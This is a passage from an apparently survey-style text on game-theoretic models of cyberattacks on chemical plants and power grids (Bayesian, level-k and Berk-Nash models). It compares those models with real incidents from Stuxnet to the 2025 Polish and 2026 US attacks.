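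Combining the two approaches would change the routing game. If an alarm only reduced the harm, the attacker would lose less by being caught. Only the risk of detection restrains the attacker in that game, so the attacker would have reason to use larger false delays.

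## A chemical plant that may or may not have an intruder

In most of the games so far, the defender knows it has an opponent and what the opponent wants. A plant operator often knows neither. Someone who logs into the plant's network may be an engineer or an intruder using an engineer's password. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *A dynamic games approach to proactive defense strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, model this problem using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant.

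### The plant

*A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) describes the Tennessee Eastman process as a test case for control methods. Gases react to form two liquid products, G and H, and the plant separates the products and recycles the unreacted gas. A controller reads 41 measurements and adjusts 12 settings, mostly valves. The reactions give off heat, and the process is unstable without control, as Martin-Villalba, Urquia and Shao note in *Implementations of the Tennessee Eastman Process in Modelica*. Researchers still use the process as a benchmark. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether reinforcement-learning controllers are safe enough to deploy.

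Huang and Zhu's plant has a conventional controller. They measure the plant's performance as hourly profit, which is output times the share of G times its price, minus operating costs. Their intruder falsifies up to two sensor readings to lower profit without setting off an alarm or shutting the plant down, because a shutdown would reveal the attack and lead to repairs. In one simulated run, the intruder lost access to one sensor after 6 hours and to the other after 36. Profit partly recovered within about 16 hours of the intruder losing the first sensor and returned to normal about 13 hours after it lost the second.

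### Types and beliefs

A player's type is its private information about what it wants or can do. The user is either legitimate or hostile. The defender is either sophisticated or primitive, and a sophisticated defender detects attacks better but pays more for staff training. Each player knows only its own type. A player's prior belief is the probability it assigns to each of the other player's possible types before seeing any action. John Harsanyi introduced such games, called Bayesian games, in 1967.

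Each player updates its belief from what the other does. If b is the defender's belief that the user is hostile, Bayes' rule gives

new b = b × P(action | hostile) / [b × P(action | hostile) + (1 − b) × P(action | legitimate)]

Suppose b is 0.2, a hostile user always asks for higher privileges on the network, and a legitimate user does so one time in four. After a request, the new belief is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. A second request would raise it to 0.8. If a hostile user also asked only one time in four, the belief would stay at 0.2.

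To save memory, Huang and Zhu's players update their beliefs from a summary of past actions, such as the user's privilege level. The probability of each level is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs of actions that lead to it.

### Three stages

At the first stage, the user emails an ordinary employee, a manager or an avatar, a fake profile that the defender has put online. The defender can pay to train either employees or managers to recognise malicious emails. An intruder who writes to an avatar ends up in quarantine. At the second stage, the user may try to gain higher privileges, and the defender permits or restricts this. The outcome is one of four privilege levels, and a higher level gives an intruder access to more sensors for longer.

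In the last stage, the user sends commands with or without encryption, and the defender monitors either selectively or completely. Selective monitoring misses malicious commands if the user encrypts them. The table gives example payoffs against a hostile user, with the defender's payoff listed first.

| | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective monitoring | 10, 0 | 4, 6 |
| Complete monitoring | 8, 0 | 7, −9 |

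A legitimate user always encrypts for privacy, which gives the defender 10 with selective monitoring and 8 with complete monitoring. Complete monitoring is therefore better for the defender only if the chance of an attack is above 0.4. If the defender believes the probability of an intruder is below 0.4, it never monitors completely, and the intruder always attacks and gains 6. If that probability is above 0.4, the defender monitors completely 40 per cent of the time. The intruder then attacks just often enough to keep the overall chance of an attack at 0.4, and gains nothing on average. The defender's expected payoff falls from 10 when the probability of an intruder is 0 to 7.6 when it is 0.4, and stays at 7.6 for higher probabilities.

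### Computing policies and beliefs together

The policies depend on the beliefs, and the beliefs depend on the policies. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a pair of policies, together with beliefs, that meets two conditions. From every stage and state onwards, no type of either player gains by changing its policy alone, given its beliefs. The beliefs must also follow from the policies by Bayes' rule. Huang and Zhu search for one in four steps:

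1. Guess each player's belief at every state of every stage.
2. Work backwards from the last stage. Solve the game at each state for the guessed beliefs, adding the value of the next state to the immediate payoffs.
3. Work forwards from the first stage, and use the policies from step 2 to recompute the beliefs.
4. Stop if no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy under the new beliefs. Otherwise, return to step 2.

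Huang and Zhu report that this algorithm converged quickly on their plant, but it can also cycle. Suppose the prior is 0.2, legitimate users ask for privileges one time in four, and an intruder must ask, at a small cost, to reach the last stage above. If the belief after a request starts at 0.2, the defender does not monitor completely, so the intruder always asks. Step 3 then raises the belief to 0.5, and the intruder gains nothing at the last stage, so it stops asking. The next update lowers the belief after a request to 0, so the intruder asks again. At the equilibrium, the intruder asks two times in three, which makes the belief 0.4, but the algorithm keeps moving the belief between 0.5 and 0.

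No universal algorithm separates the beliefs from the policies, according to Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*. They also alternate forward and backward passes, for linear zero-sum games in which each player has its own noisy sensors. A further difficulty is that each player has to consider what the other believes, what the other believes about its own beliefs, and so on without end. Guan and colleagues cut this off by assuming that each player takes the other's estimate of the state to be the same as its own. (Players who stop reasoning early are the subject of "An operator and an intruder who reason only a few steps ahead".)

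### Several equilibria

The plant game is general-sum mainly because the user may be legitimate. At the second stage, the defender and an intruder have exactly opposite interests, but the defender and an engineer gain or lose together. The table gives example payoffs, with the defender's first. If the user does not ask for privileges, everyone gets 0.

| | Legitimate user asks | Hostile user asks |
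| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender permits | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| Defender restricts | −2, −2 | 1, −1 |

Leaving out the later stages, this game has three kinds of equilibrium when the defender's belief is 0.2:

| Equilibrium | Defender's payoff | Legitimate user's payoff | Intruder's payoff | Belief after a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defender always permits, both types always ask | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
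| Defender restricts half the time, intruder always asks, legitimate user asks one time in four | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defender always restricts, nobody asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a policy from one does equally well against a policy from another. But in this game, a defender who always restricts gets −1.4 if both types of user still ask, which is worse than in any of the three equilibria. Each side therefore has to guess which equilibrium the other is playing. The meaning of a request also depends on the equilibrium, as the last column shows.

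In the third equilibrium, a request has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Huang and Zhu reset the belief to the prior in such cases. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use a stricter definition of equilibrium that also constrains beliefs after unexpected actions. Their algorithm divides the probability evenly among the most plausible explanations. They proved that it converges in two-player zero-sum games. In about 2,000 generated general-sum games with payoffs around 10, the most a player could gain by changing one decision averaged about 0.01.

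General-sum equilibria are also harder to compute. In the two-sensor game, a linear program could minimise the controller's worst case without knowing the attacker's policy, because the attacker's gain was the controller's loss. In a general-sum game, each policy has to be a best response to the other, so the equations multiply one player's unknown probabilities by the other's. Huang and Zhu write each stage as a nonlinear optimisation problem whose maximum is zero. Every equilibrium reaches that maximum, so the solver returns one of them and the optimisation gives no basis for preferring it to the others.

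If the defender commits to a policy first, as with the thief in the two-sensor game, some of the guesswork goes away because the attacker only has to respond. But if the defender doesn't know the attacker's type, finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard (*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, 2025), so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

### Results for the plant

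Using their own payoffs, Huang and Zhu found a similar threshold at the last stage. Once the defender thought the user was likely enough to be hostile, it chose complete monitoring more often, and the intruder attacked less and gained nothing. Legitimate users always encrypted and lost nothing from the extra monitoring.

Acting earlier also helped the defender. When the defender initially thought an intruder was more likely, the intruder more often ended up at one of the two lowest privilege levels. If the intruder's initial research on the company failed, the defender's payoff was up to 41 per cent higher and the intruder's up to 38 per cent lower. A sophisticated defender's payoff was up to 56 per cent higher than a primitive one's.

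Updating the belief generally moved it towards the truth, and helped most when the prior was far off. Huang and Zhu also tested an intruder who controls the defender's belief directly. The defender's payoff rose in steps as the false belief approached the truth, because the defender changes its policy only when its belief crosses certain thresholds.

A defender can also deceive, by hiding whether it is sophisticated. At the last stage, the intruder attacked less once it thought the defender was probably sophisticated, so a primitive defender did as well as a sophisticated one. But this bluff works only if intruders have some reason to think that most defenders are sophisticated, and the model assumes this belief without giving a reason for it.

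Knowing the user's type was still better for the defender than any deception. A sophisticated defender lost up to $55,570 by not knowing the user's type, and hiding its own type reduced this loss to $35,570. The paper describes this as a reduction of 64 per cent, but it is 36 per cent, since $35,570 is 64 per cent of $55,570.

Observation changes only the beliefs in this system. Huang and Zhu compute the policies from a model in which the payoffs, the rules for moving between states and the possible types are known in advance. A defender using minimax-Q, by contrast, learns values from play but has no belief about who its opponent is. Huang and Zhu say the main challenge of their approach is identifying the payoffs and possible actions.

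### Where the prior comes from

Bayesian games usually assume a common prior, meaning both sides start from the same known probabilities of each type. Huang and Zhu instead let each player base its starting belief on its own past experience, or use equal probabilities if it has none. But their computation uses both players' beliefs at once, so each side must in effect know the other's starting belief.

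A prior of 0.5 that a user is hostile would be a poor choice for most plants. If one user in a thousand is hostile, a defender with the last-stage payoffs above should never monitor completely. A defender who starts at 0.5 does so 40 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 0.8 per user, or 8 per cent of normal income. With the earlier request probabilities, a defender who starts from the correct prior would need to see five requests for privileges before its belief rose above 0.4. The three-stage game allows only two updates before the last stage, so the prior largely determines the result.

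An operator could estimate the share of hostile users from its own incident records, or from those of similar plants. Undetected intruders appear in these records as legitimate users, so the estimate would probably be too low. The share also isn't fixed, because intruders choose their targets and may avoid well-defended plants. The intruder's belief about the defender is even harder to estimate, since the operator has no records of it. The section "What the attackers of real plants and grids knew" covers the evidence on real intruders. But the operator may not need an exact number. In the last-stage example, the defender's policy depends only on whether the belief is above or below 0.4, so an operator could solve the game for a range of priors and see where the policy changes.

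Some recent security games still assume that all players know the probability of each type of player. In *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025), a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, and all the players know how likely an insider is to be malicious, careless or bribed.

Other work lets the players learn the probabilities. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, write that the usual assumption "rarely holds in practical applications". Their players start from different priors and play repeatedly, and their policies converge to the equilibrium for the true probabilities. But the model assumes that all players know each other's priors and learn each other's types after each round. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, assume less, because their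 defender commits to a policy without knowing the attacker types' goals or probabilities. If the defender learns the attacker's type after each round, its average loss relative to the best commitment shrinks towards zero. If it sees only the attacker's actions, its total loss by the same measure can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the attacker's payoffs. A plant operator usually learns a user's type only after catching an intruder, so it is often closer to the second case.

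The true type may also be missing from the defender's list. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Many organisations responded as if it were ransomware, but its purpose was destruction. In their game, each player has a conjecture about the system and its opponent that may be wrong, and updates it with Bayes' rule. They proved that the conjectures converge to the best fit among those the player considers, though that fit can still be poor if none of them is close to the truth. On a test system with 64 virtual servers, their method blocked a larger share of attacks than Snort, a widely used intrusion-prevention program. Their game is zero-sum, so it avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria with different values.

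## An operator and an intruder who reason only a few steps ahead

Each player in the chemical-plant game works out a full equilibrium, even though the players may not know whom they face. People under time pressure rarely reason that far. In *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012) wanted to predict what a human grid operator and a human intruder would do in a contest new to both, so they limited each player's depth of reasoning.

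### The feeder and the two rewards

Their grid is a single distribution line with three nodes. A transformer at node 1 sets the voltage V₁, node 2 stands for the customers, and node 3 is a generator. At each step the operator can raise or lower V₁ by 0.02 of its nominal value or leave it alone. The intruder controls the generator's reactive power q. With average demand and a generator that produces one unit of real power, the equations come to

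V₂ = V₁ − 0.034 + 0.03q

V₃ = V₁ − 0.004 + 0.06q

The rewards at each step are

operator: −((V₂ − 1)/0.05)² − ((V₃ − 1)/0.05)²

intruder: 1 if V₂ is below 0.95 or above 1.05, otherwise 0

The operator and the intruder can both prefer the same state, so the game is not zero-sum. If V₁ is 1.00 and q is 1.4, V₃ rises to 1.08, and the operator loses 2.6 while the intruder gains nothing. If V₁ is 0.98 and q is 0, V₂ is 0.946, and the operator loses 1.4 while the intruder gains 1, which is better for both players.

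The operator sees all three voltages and the power flowing into the line, but not the generator's output. The intruder sees V₂, V₃ and the generator's output, but not V₁. All these readings are true, unlike those in the game of false voltage reports. Each player also remembers its last move and one summary number. The operator's number records whether V₃ has recently moved in the same direction as V₁, as it should when nobody interferes.

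### Computing one level at a time

Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who follows a fixed habit. A level-1 player plays a best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which people typically reason one or two levels deep.

In the two-sensor game, each level is the next step in the cycle of best responses, but each player stops at some level and stays there. If the level-0 controller always relies on B, the level-2 controller always relies on A. The level-2 controller loses nothing to a level-1 attacker and 10 to a level-3 attacker, while the minimax policy loses 3.33 to either.

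Many models let level-0 players choose at random, but Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic for trained operators. Their level-0 operator sets V₁ to bring the average of V₂ and V₃ as close to 1 as possible, without considering later steps. Their level-0 intruder changes q slowly, so that the operator compensates, and then suddenly reverses q.

A level-k player trains against an opponent fixed at level k − 1, so each level is a single-player reinforcement learning problem. Lee and colleagues used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates of each action's value using the action the learner actually takes next. A neural network stored the estimates. The player chooses one policy for all 100 steps, so the number of steps does not add to the difficulty. An operator who planned every move separately would have to compare 3¹⁰⁰ sequences.

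### What each level learned

The level-0 operator makes the intruder's attack more effective by lowering V₁ while q drifts upwards. If the generator's limit is 1, the operator lowers V₁ to 0.98. When the intruder then reverses q to −1, V₂ drops to 0.916, and the operator needs two steps to bring it back above 0.95. The level-1 operator learned to hold V₁ at 1.02 for generator limits between 0.8 and 1.4. With a limit of 1, the same reversal then lowers V₂ only to 0.956. This policy keeps voltages slightly too high on average but protects against the sudden drop.

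The level-1 intruder instead learned to time its changes so that the level-0 operator's corrections added to them, which raised the largest swing in V₂ from about 0.04 to 0.06 for a generator limit of 0.7.

Against this intruder, the level-1 operator received little or no more reward than the level-0 operator. It kept V₂ mostly within limits, which reduced the intruder's reward for middle-sized generators, but it let V₃ go far outside its limits. The level-2 operator learned to move V₁ against the intruder's rhythm, and did better for every size of generator. The level-2 intruder did no better than the level-1 intruder against any operator. Lee and colleagues suggest that the intruder's policies may be close to a fixed point. It's also possible that the learning algorithm missed a better response, since nobody computed the best response exactly.

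### An operator who is not sure that anyone is there

Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security*, extended the model to an operator who doesn't know whether an intruder is present. A random draw at the start of each run determines whether there is one. They studied only a level-1 operator against a level-0 intruder.

An operator trained without an intruder was deceived by the drift and reversal when an intruder appeared halfway through a run. An operator trained with an intruder in half the runs kept V₁ nearly steady and V₂ within limits. Operators trained with an intruder in fewer than 10 per cent of runs did poorly because they saw too few attacks to learn from. Backhaus and colleagues therefore trained all later operators at 20 per cent, even though the researchers later assumed a 1 per cent chance of attack. In Huang and Zhu's game the prior belief expresses how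 likely an intruder is, but here it also determines how much practice the operator gets against attacks.

Backhaus and colleagues then used the model to estimate whether the generator is worth having. They assumed that its energy was worth $80 per megawatt-hour and that each voltage disturbance cost a sensitive customer $300. With one such customer on the line and a 1 per cent chance of attack, each extra megawatt of generator cost $108 an hour in disturbances, more than its energy was worth. The generator would break even if each disturbance cost about $222. But this calculation assumes a level-0 intruder, and in the 2012 simulations a level-1 intruder did more damage to the same kind of operator, so the true cost could be higher.

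### Do people play like this?

Lee and colleagues had no data on human players, and said that fitting the model to such data was perhaps the most important next step. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) have since tested a related model on 80 people who work in software and IT services. In each of 40 rounds, a participant chose one of six cloud assets to protect while a learning program chose one to attack. Half the participants also saw forecasts that assumed a level-0 attacker, which is the information a level-1 defender would use.

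The forecasts did not reliably improve results overall. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped acting at random, participants who saw the forecasts protected 1.5 percentage points more of the data, a gap that could easily be chance. The study could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and participants chose which version of the game to join. Unlike the automated defenders, people were more likely to protect the same asset again after a success than after a failure, so level-1 reasoning alone would not fully describe them. The experiment provides no evidence about how deeply human intruders think, because the attacker was a program.

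### A mixture of attackers

A level-k defender assumes that the attacker reasons exactly one level below it. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, the defender instead assigns probabilities to all lower levels. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) applies this model to a test grid with five nodes and six transmission lines. The attacker falsifies data to make the protection system disconnect a healthy line, and the operator can secure the data for one line. The game is zero-sum, and the operator's loss is the extra cost of generation and repair.

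Their levels differ in what the attacker knows as much as in how many steps ahead it reasons. A level-0 attacker picks a line at random, a level-1 attacker picks the line carrying the most power (line 1), and a level-2 attacker calculates which line would cost the most to lose (line 3). The table gives the operator's expected loss in thousands of dollars, calculated from their payoffs.

| Operator's policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
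| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium (random choice of line) | 110.2 | 110.2 | 110.2 |
| Always secure line 1 | 110.0 | 38.8 | 142.3 |
| Always secure line 3 | 109.3 | 139.5 | 38.6 |

Even a blocked attack leaves a loss of about $39,000, because data from other nodes can fail without an attack.

Sanjab and Saad weight the three levels in proportion 1 : τ : τ², so a larger τ means more capable attackers. The operator's best choice is line 1 when τ is below about 1 and line 3 when it is above. They report that this choice improves on the equilibrium policy by 78 per cent at τ = 0.5, 67 per cent at τ = 1 and 55 per cent at τ = 5, and conclude that the gain shrinks as attackers become more capable. But their payoff table gives savings of about 14, 13 and 48 per cent, so the gain is largest against the most capable attackers. This is because the operator can't anticipate a random attacker,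 whereas the level-2 attacker always attacks line 3.

In the same table, always securing line 1 saves about $71,000 compared with the equilibrium if the attacker chooses line 1, but costs $32,000 more if the attacker chooses line 3. It is cheaper on average than the equilibrium if the chance of a level-1 attacker is above 31 per cent. An attacker who knows that the operator always secures line 3 can attack line 2 instead, which costs the operator $141,000.

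An operator can also gamble only part of the time. Suppose it secures line 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise follows the equilibrium policy. Its loss is then about $92,000 if the attacker chooses line 1, and at most about $118,000 otherwise. Its worst-case loss is still limited, but the limit is higher than under the minimax policy.

### Hedging against the wrong depth

*Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira, 2025) replaces the average over lower levels with the worst case. The defender chooses which nodes of a network to monitor with sensors, and the attacker chooses where to inject false signals without setting off an alarm. A level-k defender places sensors to minimise the sum of their cost and the greatest damage that any attacker below level k could do. If all sensors cost the same, a defender exactly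 one level above the attacker never does worse than a defender at the attacker's level.

The ceiling on damage still covers only the attackers on the defender's list, but the list grows with each level, much as the collection of attacks does in the double oracle method. Once the list includes the best attack against the current defence, higher levels add nothing, and it follows from the definitions that the defence is the best fixed choice against every attack in the model. The defender then has a worst-case guarantee again and no longer needs to guess how many steps ahead the attacker reasons.

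Assuming a perfectly rational attacker is not always the cautious choice. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study a defender who commits to a policy for placing decoys on a network. They compare a policy designed for an attacker who always picks the best target with one designed for an attacker who usually picks a good target but sometimes errs. The policy for the imperfect attacker did better, by 46 to 175 per cent, in all 144 tests in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. The usual theory assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that suits the defender, and the networks they tested contained many such ties.

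In the two-sensor game, the controller commits to relying on A 79 per cent of the time, which leaves the thief only slightly better off falsifying B. If the thief chooses each sensor with probability proportional to exp(gain), it falsifies A almost half the time, and the controller loses 4.30 on average instead of 1.05. Relying on A 58 per cent of the time reduces this loss to 2.47, and the controller loses 2.10 if the thief is perfectly rational. The 58 per cent policy protects against small errors by a thief whose goals the controller knows, but it loses 5.8 against a saboteur.

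### Wrong models that seem to fit

A player may also learn about its opponent during the game but never consider the right explanation. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines where such learning can settle. Each player has a set of possible models of the world, which may not include the true one. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal given its belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the models in the set that fit best. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to observations with their true probabilities. The players' own policies affect what they observe, so the best-fitting model depends on how they play.

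Suppose that guarding a substation costs 2 a day and prevents a loss of 10 if an attack comes. An intruder who can see the guard attacks on 5 per cent of guarded days and 50 per cent of unguarded days. The operator believes that attacks come at a fixed rate, whether or not there is a guard. If it always guards, it sees a rate of 5 per cent and decides that guarding is a waste. If it never guards, it sees 50 per cent and decides to guard. It settles at guarding two days in three, which leads to attacks on 20 per cent of days. At that rate, guarding and not guarding are equally good under its model.

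The overall record matches the operator's belief, but the policy costs 3 a day, while guarding every day would cost 2. The operator could discover the mistake by comparing guarded and unguarded days, but it has no reason to do so because its model has a single rate.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it must settle. When the players' models include the truth and the data can single out one model, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2020), players may differ even more, because they may perceive different games.

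In the network-defence game of Hammar and colleagues, the defender uses this kind of learning to estimate the attacker's depth, meaning how many steps ahead the attacker plans. When the depth could be one or two steps, the defender's belief settled on the correct depth after five time steps. The defender did worse the further its guess was from the true depth. Learning took longer when there were more possible depths, averaging 7 minutes for two and 137 minutes for eight.

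A defender can replace part of its guess about how far ahead the intruder plans with evidence, but only if the contest lasts long enough. Lee and colleagues intended level-k reasoning for short, unfamiliar encounters, and expected players who meet repeatedly to come closer to an equilibrium. A patient intruder could also plan only one step ahead until the defender's belief has settled, and then plan further. The attacker modeled by Arslantas and colleagues manipulates a learning defender in a similar way.

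## What the attackers of real plants and grids knew

The attackers in the models usually know the plant's equations and the controller's policy. Investigators have reconstructed enough attacks on real plants and grids to check how realistic that assumption is.

### From Stuxnet to Triton

Stuxnet, a sabotage program that researchers discovered in 2010, targeted only the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its makers knew the plant in great detail. The program looked for one particular arrangement of centrifuges and sabotaged only systems that had it. It changed the centrifuges' speed for short periods, weeks apart, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, a technique called a replay attack. The long gaps suggest that the makers wanted slow, unexplained damage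 rather than one big accident. But the program also spread to about 100,000 computers, which made its discovery much more likely.

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. They opened circuit breakers through the operators' own control software, and some operators watched it happen on their screens. To slow the recovery, the intruders also disabled control equipment and flooded a call centre with calls, but crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

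A second attack, on 17 December 2016, shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. This time the attackers' software sent the commands itself, in the protocols that grid equipment uses. Another component was supposed to disable the relays that protect the lines, but a programming mistake made it fail. Analysts at the security company Dragos later argued that the attackers expected the operators to restore power quickly and wanted them to do it without that protection, which could have wrecked equipment. If so, the attackers had planned a best response to the operators' habits, which is level-1 reasoning.

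In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia attacked the safety system, a separate controller that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Their program, Triton, could reprogram this controller even though the manufacturer had never published its communication protocol, so they had probably practised on an identical controller. A fault in the attack made the safety system shut the plant down twice, and investigators found the program after the second shutdown. Disabling a safety system does no damage by itself, so the intruders probably meant to create a dangerous condition later, or wanted to be able to. In 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

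### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At the large heat plant, suspicious activity had begun in March, directed particularly at the industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was behind the activity in spring and in December. In December, security software stopped the data-destroying program on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly modified version, which also failed.

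At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that lets the distribution companies monitor and control the sites, but the farms kept generating. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. The attackers in Pan and colleagues' grid model learned which lines to attack to do the most damage, whereas these attackers seem to have hit whatever they could reach. Their method was crude, because if it failed on one device, it did not try the remaining devices in that part of the network.

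A smaller heat plant, serving about 50,000 residents, came under attack the same morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the intruder explored the plant's network from 18 to 25 December, then stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked the operators out of them. The staff reloaded the controllers from backups while the intruder was still in the network, and no customer lost heat. The intruder also failed to reach some motor drives, most likely because it had not explored the network well enough.

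The plant's staff first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks that day. In Huang and Zhu's terms, the two started from different prior beliefs, so they drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

Even the attackers' identity was disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attacks to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos linked them with moderate confidence to a different group. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports a formal attribution to the FSB in July 2026, though CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

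### Attacks in 2026

Seven US agencies describe a continuing campaign in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March 2026, a group linked to Iran has disrupted industrial controllers at water, energy and government sites. The group copied the control programs before altering or deleting parts of them. At one site, the altered program kept its normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the plant within safe limits. The group also falsified data on operators' displays and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a plant could become unsafe without anyone noticing. The agencies believe the group wants to cause disruption in the United States.

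In late July, attackers cut off water utilities in at least seven states from their own controllers. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the reported effects but does not name the attackers. More than 30 of the targets were in Minnesota. The town of Braham lost its water plant for a time, while Plymouth kept operating by hand, according to The Hacker News (2026). US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

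In the same month, a small British generator was offline for four days. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, quotes a former government adviser who says that nothing is public about how it happened. The government has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. So we can learn little from this case about what the attackers knew.

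It is unclear whether cyberattacks or physical attacks caused the power cuts in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the US operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* reports that US officials told The New York Times that cyberattacks caused them. But videos and photographs show heavy physical damage at three or more substations, and experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* think this damage alone could explain the outages. One of them, a retired US admiral, estimates that choosing the cyber targets took months and choosing the physical ones took days. If physical damage was the main cause, a designer who included only digital attacks in the attack set would have left it out.

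### Learned controllers and the attackers of the models

None of these attacks is publicly known to have involved a learned controller, and the Polish and US reports name only conventional industrial devices. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few plants used them before 2023 and an attack on one could be mistaken for a malfunction, as the attack on the smaller Polish plant nearly was. CERT Polska thinks the attackers probably used a language model to write a function in the program that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturer. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

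| Attack | Preparation | False readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet | Years | Old readings replayed to operators |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Months | None reported |
| Triton, 2017 | About a year or more | None reported |
| Poland, large heat plant | Up to nine months | None reported |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | 11 days | None reported |
| US control programs, 2026 | Unknown | False data on operators' displays |
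| US water utilities, July 2026 | Unknown | None reported |

Attackers who prepared longer did not reliably do more damage. In Poland, an intruder stopped a turbine after 11 days, while up to nine months of work at the larger plant ended with the attack program being blocked.

False readings also played a different role in the real attacks than in the models. In the voltage game, a false reading does harm by making a working controller act wrongly. In the two real cases with false data, the attackers were already changing the plant's behaviour directly, and the false data kept the human operators from noticing. An attacker who can rewrite the controller doesn't need to trick it, so the games of false measurements are most relevant to plants whose controller is better protected than its sensors.

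In most of the games, the defender's policy also keeps running throughout, but the attackers in Poland and at the US water utilities locked operators out, and others rewrote the control program. Zhan and Jin's routing game comes closest to these attacks, because its attacker overrides the router's choice.

Most of the real attackers knew the equipment better than the plant. The software that disabled some devices at the Polish farms had a version number that none of the sites used, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere. The FBI and EPA warn that several of the affected utilities had similar network set-ups from outside suppliers, which may let an attacker reuse a method that worked at one utility on others. The models mostly have one attacker studying one plant, so they leave out this kind of knowledge.

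Some of the models' stronger assumptions still look reasonable. An intruder who copies a plant's control program has the controller's policy and could presumably copy a neural network too, so Chung and Zhang's attacker, who has full access to the network, is plausible. But there is no public evidence of an attacker who tracks a defender's learning rule, as the attacker in "Protecting a bank of servers with a defender that learns" does.

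Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries*, use the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid to justify assuming a very well-informed opponent. Their operator plans how to split a failing grid into separate islands. The attacker can take over a limited number of substations, knows the grid's layout and power flows, and sees the operator's plan before striking. The intruders in Ukraine did take over substations, but they seem to have needed access to the operators' controls more than knowledge of any plan. The assumption is still cautious, like the all-seeing attacker in the routing game. In tests on six standard grids, planning for this attacker did better than ignoring attackers in about 44 per cent of cases, and reduced the disruption to power flow by about 12 megawatts on average.

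### Why defenders rarely use these games

Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers to find out why defenders rarely use game models. The papers cover setting up intrusion detectors, resisting long-running targeted intrusions, changing a system's configuration to confuse attackers, and sharing information about threats. According to Collins and colleagues, computing the usual solution, an equilibrium, requires complete information about the game, including what the attacker can do and what it prefers. Defenders seldom know either. If they use poor estimates, they get poor answers, and if they have no estimates, they can't compute a solution.

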